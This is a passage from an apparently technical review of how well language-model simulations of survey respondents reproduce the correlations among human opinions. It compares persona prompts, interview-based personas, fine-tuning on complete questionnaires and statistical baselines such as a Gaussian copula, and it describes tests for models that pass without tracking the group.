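Bang and colleagues also tested the method on the policy survey with parts removed or replaced. Leaving out the departures from the party's views raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. The value ratings helped on Qwen but hurt on Gemma. Replacing all the added political characteristics with invented hobbies and routines raised the error to 2.10 on Qwen and 2.51 on Gemma, so a longer prompt alone did not produce the improvement.

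Linking departures to political engagement slightly increased the correlation error on the policy survey, although it improved reliability. It was more useful on the spending survey with Qwen, where correlations were 0.91 times the human level with it and 0.58 times without it. The method assumes that people who rarely follow politics have unusual but stable opinions, whereas Freeder and colleagues found that people who don't know the parties' positions often have unstable ones. Bang and colleagues point out that reliability in their survey was no lower among people with weaker party ties. But party ties are only a rough substitute for engagement, which none of their surveys measured.

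On Qwen, the language model contributed little to the improvement. When the researchers applied the same departures directly to the answer probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt, the error at 90 percent of human reliability was 1.74, compared with 1.65 for the full method and 2.51 for the plain list of traits. On Gemma, the direct adjustment gave an error of 2.46 and the full method 1.70, so the prompt mattered a great deal for that model.

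Qwen also did not carry a respondent's departures over to other subjects. When the prompt stated departures only for climate, banks and infrastructure, Qwen's correlations involving veterans' care and taxes stayed 1.53 times as strong as people's, almost the same as with a list of traits. A researcher therefore has to name every subject in advance.

Results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. When the researchers matched distributions only to the whole sample, the method's correlation error was 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. When they matched distributions within each party, its error was 2.22, worse than the best alternative's 1.91. If the prompt said that a persona departed from its party's usual views on a subject, GPT-6.1-Sol applied that departure to every question on the subject, which made correlations within subjects 2.05 times as strong as people's. Someone who is unusually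 liberal on climate for a Republican may still oppose a particular climate policy, but the prompt did not allow for such exceptions.

On the spending survey, which has one question per subject, the average correlation was close to the human level (0.91 times with Qwen and 0.97 times with Gemma), but the correlation matrices were still about twice as far from people's as a second human sample's was. Some pairs of subjects must therefore be too strongly correlated and others too weakly. One likely reason is that the departures are drawn independently for each subject. If people who are unusually conservative on crime also tend to be unusually conservative on terrorism, these draws can't reproduce that link.

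### What real people's own accounts add

Interviews can supply the individual differences that Bang and colleagues draw at random. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and answered them again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant, using different kinds of information about them. The table shows how often it matched the participant's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions.

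| Information in the prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched people's answers 59.3 percent of the time, so demographic traits added almost nothing to accuracy. Combining the interview and survey answers also made the opinion structure more realistic. It removed 60 percent of the excess in both the average correlation between questions and the links between attitudes and ideology, and 64 percent of the excess in the first principal component's share of the variance. For example, if demographic personas made correlations twice as strong as people's, removing 60 percent of the excess would leave them 1.4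 times as strong.

Random answers alone can't explain this improvement, because they would have made the model worse at predicting individuals. But all three metrics measure the strength of the correlations, so they could improve even if the model linked the wrong questions. Real links between opinions may also carry over from the survey answers in the prompt, as happened when GPT-3 received people's answers to 11 of 12 questions. Park and colleagues withheld the answer to each question being predicted and removed questions that overlapped closely with others, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. They also chose the distortion measures and the combined persona after registering their plan for the study.

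Even with more information about each person, the structure can still be wrong. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models people's earlier survey answers and had the models complete personality questionnaires as those people. Answers related to the personality traits helped much more than demographic facts, and using only the most relevant answers worked nearly as well as using everything. Relations between whole traits became more realistic, but no combination of model and information in the main comparison reached *metric invariance*, which requires each question to be as strongly tied to its trait among simulated people as among real ones. More than half of the questions differed, and many were tied too strongly to the others measuring the same trait. These are personality questions, so the result may not hold for opinions on policy.

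Interviews may not make even the answers to single questions accurate. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a preprint in which the survey company Prolific simulated 996 Americans. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variety in the simulated answers, but asking the model directly for the whole population's distribution, without personas, was more accurate. Asking for a probability distribution for each persona instead of one answer reduced the error by 35 to 48 percent. The article gives no results for correlations.

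These personas also require the researcher to have interviewed or surveyed the people being simulated. They could be useful for asking those people new questions, but they can't describe a group that nobody has studied. Bang and colleagues need only published totals once they have chosen their settings, but they used individual answers from one survey to choose those settings.

### Can a fixed persona ever be enough?

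*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) argues that no persona written in advance can be enough, however detailed, because people behave differently in different situations. For example, a resident might ignore a flood warning from the city but leave when a neighbour knocks, so a persona described as "distrusts authorities" would mislead an official who is testing warnings.

Their argument concerns the part of a person's behaviour that remains after removing the person's average across situations and each situation's average across people. They divide this remainder into a part typical of the person's type and a part specific to the person:

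$$R_{p,c} = m(\lambda_p, c) + \Delta_{p,c}$$

Here $p$ is the person, $c$ the situation, $\lambda_p$ the person's type and $\Delta_{p,c}$ the specific part. For example, two people may both distrust doctors but react differently to the same advertisement for a clinical trial.

A simulation with a fixed persona can use only the persona, the situation and random noise. The proof assumes that, once we know a person's type and demographic traits, neither the persona nor the situations the person is in reveal anything more about $\Delta_{p,c}$. It also assumes that the persona and the situation are independent of each other given the type, the traits and $\Delta_{p,c}$. The simulated behaviour therefore has zero covariance with $\Delta_{p,c}$. A larger model would not help, because the information is missing from its input.

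The argument depends mostly on the assumption about the persona. That assumption is plausible when the persona is a list of demographic traits, but Harry and Feng concede that interviews may violate it. In a two-hour interview, someone can explain how they treat advice from a doctor, a relative and the government. If we treat each survey question as a situation, Park and colleagues' results suggest that interviews contain information about a person's particular answers.

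Harry and Feng therefore also derive a limit for personas that reveal a little about $\Delta_{p,c}$:

$$|\operatorname{Cov}| \le 4M^2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{2}}$$

$M$ is the largest possible size of the simulated remainder and of $\Delta_{p,c}$, while $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure how much information the persona and the situation reveal. The covariance can never exceed $M^2$ anyway, so the limit adds no constraint once $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ reaches 1/8, or about 0.18 bits. If the persona's information took the form of a normally distributed score, a correlation of about 0.47 with $\Delta_{p,c}$ would be enough to reach that threshold. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a large improvement from a good interview.

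It also gives little reason to prefer Harry and Feng's alternative, in which a rule chooses an identity, such as parent or employee, for each situation and the model acts it out. The rule picks from a fixed set of identities based on the person's stored traits and the situation. One could put the traits, the identities and the rule into one long persona, and the same proof would apply to it. Their design could escape the limit only if the stored information revealed how this particular person reacts in different situations, and a fixed persona could contain that information too.

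Their experiments are inconclusive. Among 1,667 Reddit users, about 1 percent of the variation in personality scores computed from their posts was between people. In the simulations, this share was 91 percent with fixed personas, 80 percent with fixed personas plus a mention of the situation, and 29 percent with their design. But no simulation captured much of how particular people differed. The correlations with $\Delta_{p,c}$ were 0.026 and 0.025 for the fixed personas and 0.004 for their design. In a second test, they compared six effects in a published survey about clinical-trial advertisements with simulated ones. A fixed persona got the direction of five right, but got none right when one sentence about the advertisement's theme was added. Their design got two right.

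The more important objection for opinion structure is that a simulated group can have realistic correlations without reproducing any particular person. Bang and colleagues' random departures fit Harry and Feng's assumption about personas because they contain no information about the real respondent's individual opinions. They still bring the group's correlations closer to those of real people. Under its assumptions, the proof rules out predicting a particular person's specific reactions, but it still allows a simulated group with the right share of people holding each combination of opinions.

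## Can training on survey data teach the structure?

Training on survey data can teach a model how opinions are linked if the data include several answers from each person. Most survey training uses one question at a time, which improves predictions of what share of a group gives each answer but doesn't teach the model which answers come from the same people. A method from September 2026 trains on complete questionnaires instead. Models trained this way reproduce the links among related questions much better, even for questions and countries left out of training. The tests did not cover policy opinions on unrelated subjects.

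### One question at a time

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned models on SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one American group answered one question. The training part has 3,229 questions from Pew polls and covers 22 groups. The model reads a group's description and a question, then assigns a probability to each option. Training minimises

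$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = E_{q,g}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_H$ is the real distribution of answers to question $q$ in group $g$ and $p_\theta$ is the model's. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Training on survey data worked well for single questions. On OpinionQA, it reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's answers by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternative. Llama 3 70B's distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094, while the distance for a second sample of people would be 0.031. The models also improved on groups that were not in the training data.

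Training also made a model's answers depend more on the group. Suh and colleagues compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions for other education groups. After training, the predictions fitted worse the further apart the two groups' education levels were. People's own answers show the same pattern when compared across groups, but the untrained model's predictions did not. This is evidence that the trained model tracks group differences on single questions, although fine-tuning does not always help even there. In both main comparisons in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), fine-tuning made the predicted average answers less accurate.

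No term in the training loss involves two answers from the same person. In the earlier two-policy example, the bundled, unrelated and opposed populations would produce identical training data, because they differ only in how each person's answers are combined. Training on individual people's answers does not help if each answer is a separate training example. The model can then learn how likely a person with a given background is to support each policy, but not whether the supporters of one policy also support the other.

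Training on one question at a time can still change the correlations in a simulated group by correcting the average answers of people from different backgrounds. It cannot teach how answers to different questions correlate among people with the same background. OpinionGPT, trained on Reddit posts, also matched answers to single questions better without matching the correlations. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on how the answers to a question shift from one background to another. This reduced the real data needed by 53 to 69 percent, but the method still treats each question separately.

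### Learning from complete questionnaires

The same three researchers then developed FullRespondent-LLM, which fine-tunes two copies of a language model for different tasks. The *marginal model* learns to predict a person's answer to a single question from their background. Huang and colleagues average its predictions over everyone in a small population group, such as women aged 18 to 29 in one country, to estimate what share of the group gives each answer.

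The *respondent model* learns from complete questionnaires. It reads a person's background $x$ and the answers that person has given so far, then predicts the next answer. Its loss adds up the errors over all $m$ questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}(\theta) = E\left[-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(Y_{\pi_s} \mid x,\ \text{the questions and answers before } s\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order of the questions. This loss does distinguish the three populations. Once a person has supported policy A, the loss is lowest when the model's probability that they also support policy B is 1 in the bundled population, 0.5 in the unrelated one and 0 in the opposed one.

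The order is random because a model may combine answers differently when it answers the same questions in another order. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They kept the first of three questions fixed and swapped the other two, which changed the joint distribution in both sets of questions they tried. A researcher can use such changes to find some errors without any human answers, because if the two orders put a share $D$ of the population in different answer combinations, at least one order must misplace a share of $D/2$ or more.

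Random orders keep the simulation from depending on one arbitrary sequence. GReaT, an earlier method described in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), trains a language model on rows of data tables and also shuffles the column order.

Showing a model its own earlier answers may not be enough if it hasn't been trained on survey data. When Wu and Xiao showed Jev its earlier answers, the joint distribution became clearly less accurate for a set of questions about race and hardly changed for two sets about personal finances.

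### Reweighting whole questionnaires

The respondent model may combine answers realistically but still produce the wrong share of people choosing each answer. To correct these shares, Huang and colleagues generate 16 completed questionnaires for each simulated person and change how often each one is used, without altering its answers. They call this step *marginal-constrained joint projection*.

Suppose the generated questionnaires split 50/50 on two yes-or-no questions, but the marginal model predicts 60 percent yes on each. The computer rescales the shares to match the prediction for the first question, then the second, and repeats until both match.

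| Step | Yes-yes | Yes-no | No-yes | No-no | Yes on first | Yes on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Fitted to the first question | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Fitted to the second question | 0.514 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.291 | 0.623 | 0.600 |
| After many repetitions | 0.503 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.303 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

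The *odds ratio* measures how strongly the two answers are linked. It is the yes-yes share times the no-no share, divided by the product of the other two shares. Each questionnaire's final weight is the product of one factor per answer, about 1.121 for each yes and 0.870 for each no. The odds ratio stays at 16 throughout because each factor appears twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so the factors cancel out.

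Changing individual answers would weaken the link between the two questions. If the researcher turned a random fifth of the noes on each question into yeses, 60 percent would again say yes, but the odds ratio would fall to 5.6 and the correlation from 0.60 to 0.40. The projection lowers the correlation only to 0.59. The correlation can change more when the target is further from the starting point, because it also depends on the marginal distributions. If the target were 90 percent yes on both questions, the projection would still give an odds ratio of 16, but the correlation would be 0.43.

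The remaining error has two parts. Let $T$ be the real joint distribution, $Q_a$ the result of projecting onto the predicted marginals and $Q_t$ the result of projecting onto the true ones. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,Q_a) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,Q_t)}_{\text{error in the links}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,Q_a)}_{\text{error in the marginals}}$$

Suppose the real shares in the example are 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, which also give 60 percent yes on each question but an odds ratio of only 5. If the marginal model wrongly predicted 50 percent, the projection would leave the generated shares unchanged, with a total error of 0.057. Correct marginals would remove 0.025 of this error. The other 0.032 would remain because the generated answers are too strongly linked and the projection can't change the odds ratio.

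The projection therefore cannot correct the excessive links found in many simulated groups; only training the respondent model can. It can even increase the total error if the marginal model's predictions are bad enough, and it cannot produce a combination of answers that the respondent model never generated.

### Values and teaching

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 questions about teachers' confidence in their own abilities from TALIS, an international survey of teachers. In both surveys, the questions come in small sets, each measuring one thing, such as hedonism or classroom management.

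They measured how closely the answers within each set are linked with *Cronbach's alpha*. For $k$ questions with answers $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(Y_j)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(\sum_j Y_j\big)}\right)$$

If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, so alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every question in the set, alpha is 1. For two questions with equal variances and a correlation of $r$, alpha is $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 1/3 gives an alpha of 0.5.

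The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. "Item error" measures the difference between the real and simulated answers to single questions, and "alpha error" is the average absolute difference in alpha. The fixed-order model receives its earlier answers as input but is trained on the questions in one order, with a separate update for each question.

| Survey and what was new | Item error, single-question | Item error, fixed-order | Item error, full method | Alpha error, single-question | Alpha error, fixed-order | Alpha error, full method |
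|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European, questions | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| European, countries | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.493 | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| European, both | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.099 | 0.078 |
| TALIS, questions | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.642 | 0.094 | 0.008 |
| TALIS, countries | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.772 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| TALIS, both | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.776 | 0.095 | 0.001 |

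In new European countries, single-question training and the full method both had an item error of 0.014, but their alpha errors were 0.493 and 0.028, respectively. The item errors match by design because the projection fits the full method's marginals to the predictions of a model trained on single questions. The single-question model's alpha errors are large partly because the researchers drew its answers separately. The fixed-order model is a fairer comparison for the links between questions, and the full method had a lower alpha error than that model in all six tests. The same was true in all six tests with Ministral-3-8B, the other model they tried.

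Most of the improvement in alpha came from training on complete questionnaires. The projection left the alpha error on new European questions almost unchanged (0.076 before, 0.078 after). It mainly improved the marginals and the shares of people giving each combination of answers within a set. With only 1,000 training respondents, the full method had an alpha error of 0.066, compared with 0.406 for single-question training. This was still well short of the human benchmark, since two samples of real people differed by only 0.007.

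Alpha is also an easier target than a full correlation matrix. It depends on the average correlation within a set of questions that researchers wrote to measure the same thing. Each new set in the European test had two questions, so a model could predict from their wording alone that they correlate. Huang and colleagues do not compare their method with a baseline that uses only the questions' wording. In TALIS, only one set was new, so the errors of 0.008 and 0.001 each come from a single alpha value.

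Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on links between sets of questions. When they compared combinations of answers across two sets in new European countries, Qwen's error was 0.081 with the full method, 0.142 with single-question training and 0.165 with the fixed order. But both sets concerned personal values, and this measure combines errors in the marginals with errors in the links. They describe the results on their secondary measures, which include errors in individual correlations, as mixed.

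Both models have only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and each result comes from one training run. The method also requires complete questionnaires from real people, though not necessarily from the group being simulated. Public totals, such as the percentage of Democrats supporting each policy, would be enough to train on single questions but not to train the respondent model.

### Training on preferences

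Shi and Haupt had partial success with another kind of training on their simulated philosophers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with *direct preference optimisation*, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They made 3,434 pairs of answers from the responses of 226 philosophers. In each pair, the favoured answer was a philosopher's real position, such as accepting a view, and the other was its opposite, such as rejecting that view.

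| Measure | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from people in the distribution of correlations | 0.155 | 0.062 | |
| Match between the entries of the correlation matrices | 0.064 | 0.083 | |
| Variance explained by the first six components | 30.0% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Average variance per question | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.062 |

The measure that improved most compares how many correlations are weak, strong, positive or negative, regardless of which questions they link. A model could score perfectly on it even if it assigned every correlation to the wrong pair of questions. The match on particular pairs improved only slightly. The simulated philosophers also became more alike, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer. The first six components explained even more of the variance than before, which put the simulated figure further from the human one.

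Each training pair covers only one question, so this training does not directly teach links between answers either. The correlations changed because training altered how each persona answers. Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes for the loss of variety, including too little training data and a bias towards one "correct" position.

The training loss does favour such a bias. Suppose 80 percent of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 20 percent reject it. Let $h$ be the change that training makes to the logarithm of the model's odds of accepting rather than rejecting. The loss is lowest when

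$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta h}} = 0.8$$

With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.1$, $h$ is about 13.9, so training would multiply the odds of acceptance by about a million. A model that already gave the right 80/20 split would then almost always accept the view. The actual training was probably too short and gentle to go that far, but it pushes in this direction. Huang and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it is lowest when the model reproduces the real shares.

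### Questions and countries left out of training

A model trained on a group's complete questionnaires can pass the correlation test by reproducing the correlations in its training data. Statistical models that don't process language can do this too. Passing on the same questions and group therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the model could predict the group's opinions on anything else. Researchers can learn more by leaving some data out of training, and which data they leave out determines what they can test.

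| Left out of training | What the model can't simply copy | How it could still score well without tracking the group |
|---|---|---|
| Some people | Those people's questionnaires | Reproduce their group's correlations on the same questions |
| Some questions | The links involving those questions | Infer the links from similar wording |
| Some countries | Those countries' correlations | Reuse the average correlations from other countries |
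| Both questions and countries | Either of these | Combine wording with links common to many countries |

Leaving out both is the strictest of these designs, but even that may not be enough. On the same new European questions, Qwen's alpha error was 0.078 both in countries it had trained on and in new ones. The model may have adapted to the new countries, or the links may be so similar everywhere that no adaptation was necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed all information about the respondents' backgrounds, including their country, the error on new questions rose only from 0.078 to 0.102, so most of the method's success on alpha did not depend on that information.

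They also changed only the country in the prompt and compared the resulting shifts in average answers with the real differences between countries. The two correlated at 0.66, so the model's answers to single questions reflected some of the real differences. The researchers did not run the same check on correlations between answers to different questions.

Such a check would need groups whose opinions correlate differently. Suppose two questions correlate at 0.3 on average in the training countries, and at 0.25 and 0.35 in two new ones. A model that predicts 0.3 for both is off by only 0.05, even though that prediction uses no information about either country. If the new countries' correlations were 0.1 and 0.5, it would be off by 0.2 for each. A useful comparison would therefore include a baseline that always predicts the training countries' average, and a model that tracks the new countries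 should beat it.

Researchers can also leave some years out of the training data to test whether a model follows changes in opinion. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), for example, uses separate years for training and validation. A model that does well on missing years may still do poorly on new questions. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) found that a model trained on survey answers predicted opinions much better for years when a question had not been asked than for questions that were entirely missing from the training data.

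A question left out of fine-tuning may still have appeared in the model's pretraining text. Huang and colleagues removed the names of the values from their prompts but kept the questions' official wording, and published research may describe how people's answers to those questions correlate. Predicting a survey's results before anyone has answered it avoids this problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this for 22 main questions, following a preregistered plan. Fine-tuning brought the spread of the simulated answers closer to people's, but the fine-tuned models were only about as good as the original at ranking the questions by average answer. Researchers could test predicted correlations the same way if the new survey asks everyone all its questions.

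## Can a model pass the test without tracking the group?

A model can pass the test without tracking the group, because opinions correlate in similar ways across many groups, and a few facts about the political left and right are enough to reproduce many of these correlations. Researchers can detect most such passes with extra comparisons, but so far they have made these comparisons mostly for answers to single questions and rarely for correlations.

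### What 1,326 correlations are worth

The argument for the test is that it checks a model against many more numbers than a comparison of averages does. Barrie and Cerina's 52 questions have 52 averages but form 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 pairs, each with its own correlation. A model that gives moderate answers to everything may come close to many of the averages by luck, but it seems far less likely to come close to 1,326 correlations, some positive, some negative and many near zero. If the direction of each correlation were a separate coin toss, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 10^399.

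The correlations are not separate, however. Suppose that a single left-right dimension produces all of them. Each question $j$ then has a *loading* $\lambda_j$, which is its correlation with that dimension, and any two questions correlate at

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\lambda_j$$

If guns, taxes and abortion have loadings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, multiplying each pair gives their correlations: 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. A fourth question with a loading of 0.3 adds three more correlations (0.18, 0.15 and 0.12) but only one new loading. Likewise, 52 loadings determine all 1,326 correlations. Getting just the directions of the correlations right takes even less information, because the model only needs to know which answer to each question is the conservative one. It could learn that from political news without any information about the group it is simulating.

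Real opinions have more than one dimension. But the first principal component can explain as little as 12 percent of the variance even when a single dimension produces every correlation between questions, so a small share doesn't show that the question pairs are independent evidence.

This problem appears in *Plausible but Not Valid*, a study by Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė that uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 37 language models the employees' profiles and had the models fill in four questionnaires about work. They compared the loadings in people's and models' answers using Tucker's φ, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. To see how high φ goes by chance, they shuffled the question labels in the models' results.

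| Questionnaire | Average match | Average match after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 35 |

The last column leaves out models for which the analysis gave no valid solution. Work engagement has the highest match, but the match is almost as high with shuffled labels. On the last three questionnaires, people's total scores almost entirely reflect one general factor, which probably explains the high chance scores. When most questions depend on the same factor to a similar degree, shuffling their labels barely changes the match.

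### Taking out the leading dimension

A researcher can test whether a model reproduces more than the general dimension by removing that dimension from both correlation matrices and comparing what is left. To remove it, the researcher estimates the loadings $\lambda_i$ that best fit each matrix and subtracts $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ from the correlation between questions $i$ and $j$.

A hypothetical survey has two questions on taxes and two on abortion. People's answers correlate at 0.5 for questions on the same subject and at 0.2 for questions on different subjects. The best single dimension gives every pair a correlation of 0.3, which leaves a residual of 0.2 for pairs on the same subject and −0.1 for pairs on different subjects. The table compares two simulations with these people.

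| | Same subject | Different subjects | Error | Left over, same subject | Left over, different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.2 | | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| One dimension only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| All links too strong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The first simulation has less than half the root mean square error of the second, but only the second separates taxes from abortion. In this small example, a model could make that separation from the questions' wording alone, so leftover correlations between questions on different subjects are better evidence of whether it tracks the group. These correlations tend to be small, so they are hard to detect in a small sample. With 155 respondents, sampling error of about 0.08 would almost hide a leftover correlation of 0.1. With 1,000 respondents, the error would be about 0.03.

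Bang et al. and Williams et al. score whole correlation matrices without removing the leading dimension. Barrie and Cerina come closer to testing the correlations that remain after removing it, since they found that simulated opinions lacked secondary structure. This suggests that many models would do worse on those remaining correlations than on the full matrix.

Researchers can also expose a model that relies on one general dimension by looking for links in its answers that are absent from people's answers. The Lithuanian survey was designed to show that attitudes to change affect work performance through engagement. This indirect effect was 0.16 among people. It was also positive in 36 of the 37 models, but the models' median was 0.42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then chose seven other chains of three variables for which the indirect effect among people could not be distinguished from zero.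 When they pooled the models' answers, four of the seven effects were significant.

The pooled sample is much larger than the human one, so some of those four effects may be real but too small for a survey of 263 people to detect. The results for individual models avoid that problem because each model had only about 100 simulated respondents. The median model had two significant effects out of seven, and the worst had six. If there were no real effects, chance would produce about one significant effect for every three models. A model that links every favourable answer to every other one gets the real chain right but fails on the other seven.

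### The right group and the wrong one

A good score can also come from correlations that many groups share. To check for this, a researcher can simulate two groups and compare each simulation with both groups' real correlations. Let $h_{A,i}$ and $h_{B,i}$ be the real correlations for pair $i$ in groups A and B, and $m_{A,i}$ and $m_{B,i}$ the simulated ones. Subtracting the squared errors against the right group from the squared errors against the wrong group gives

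$$\sum_i\Big[(m_{A,i}-h_{B,i})^2+(m_{B,i}-h_{A,i})^2-(m_{A,i}-h_{A,i})^2-(m_{B,i}-h_{B,i})^2\Big] = 2\sum_i (m_{A,i}-m_{B,i})(h_{A,i}-h_{B,i})$$

Everything the groups have in common cancels out. The result is positive only if the simulated groups differ from each other in broadly the same way as the real ones do.

Suppose three pairs of questions correlate at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in group A and at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 in group B. One simulation gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for both groups. Another gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for group A and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for group B.

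| Simulation | A against real A | A against real B | B against real B | B against real A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Follows the groups, links too strong | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The first simulation has a much smaller error against the right group than the second does. But it fits the wrong group equally well, because its correlations don't depend on the group. The second simulation exaggerates the correlations, but its simulation of each group still fits that group better than the other.

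The comparison needs groups whose correlations differ by more than sampling error, and few such groups may exist. If demographic groups differ only in how strongly their opinions are correlated, as Boutyline and Vaisey found, a model could pass by making every correlation slightly stronger for one group, such as university graduates. The model would then be tracking the group only in a limited way, by adjusting one number per group. Rescaling the correlation matrices to the same average strength would show whether the model also reproduces differences in the pattern of correlations.

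No published study seems to have compared simulated correlations with those of both the group being simulated and a different group. Williams and colleagues' data don't allow this comparison because their ten groups share a single correlation matrix.

For single questions, the evidence is mixed. Robbani's tests of Mistral-7B used groups defined by two traits, such as age and party. For two of the three pairs of traits tested, the model's prediction for a group was no closer to that group's answers than to another group's. A baseline that ignored the group and predicted the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question did far better than the model. For groups defined by age and party, its error was 0.133, compared with 0.300 for the model. The baseline had the advantage of real answers to each question, but its low error shows that a prediction can be quite accurate without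 depending on the group.

Recent models seem to respond more to the group in the prompt. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each profile and measured how far the answers moved, in standard deviations of people's scores.

| Fact changed | Average shift in models | Average difference among people |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
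| Woman or man | 0.06 | none detected |

When the researchers changed whether someone was a manager, the models' scores moved in the same direction as the human difference in 99.6 percent of cases. The human figure for education is uncertain because only 15 people had secondary education. The manager result is evidence that the models' average answers track at least one real difference between groups, but it doesn't show that the models would link opinions differently for managers and other employees.

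Countries would be natural groups to test next because their opinions can differ more. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves four recent models' answers towards that country's, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country combinations. It compares the distributions of answers, so the correlations between questions remain to be tested.

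### A match with no language model

A statistical model with no information about what the questions mean can also pass the test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a *Gaussian copula*. A copula describes how several variables go together, separately from how each one is distributed, and the Gaussian kind takes its links from a normal distribution. To create an artificial respondent, the computer draws one number per question from normal distributions with the correlation matrix $R$. It then turns each number into a percentile and each percentile into an answer:

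$$Z \sim N(0,R), \qquad X_j = F_j^{-1}\big(\Phi(Z_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a normally distributed number into a percentile, and $F_j^{-1}$ finds the answer at that percentile of the real answers to question $j$. For example, a number of 0.5 is at the 69th percentile. If 30 percent of people disagree, 50 percent are neutral and 20 percent agree, that percentile falls among the neutral answers, so the artificial respondent is neutral. The numbers for correlated questions tend to be high or low together, so the answers are correlated too.

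The researchers fitted a copula to 163 of the employees and used it to create answers for the other 100. They gave each simulation an overall score that combines the distributions of answers, the correlations, reliability, the indirect effect described above and differences between groups. A perfect match scores 1. The last column shows the correlation between the entries of the simulated and human matrices.

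| Source of the answers | Overall score | Match on correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.886 | 0.923 |
| A separate sample of 53 people | 0.825 | 0.762 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 | 0.805 |
| MiniMax-M3, best language model overall | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, best language model on correlations | 0.809 | 0.807 |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that most of a language model's success comes from the structure of the questionnaires and requires no particular understanding of Lithuanian employees. But their comparison favours the copula. They scored every simulation except the sample of 53 against all 263 employees, including the 163 they had used to fit the copula. The language models received only 11 facts about each person and no survey answers, yet the best of them matched the correlations as well as the copula did. The order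 of the top two also depends on how the overall score weights its parts. With more weight on the indirect effect and group differences, the best language model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

In a narrow sense, the copula does track the group, because different answers from those 163 people would have produced a different copula. But it can't generate answers to a new question, and it will keep producing the correlations of spring 2020 even if Lithuanian employees' opinions later change. A high score on a fixed set of questions therefore can't show that a language model could do more than the copula.

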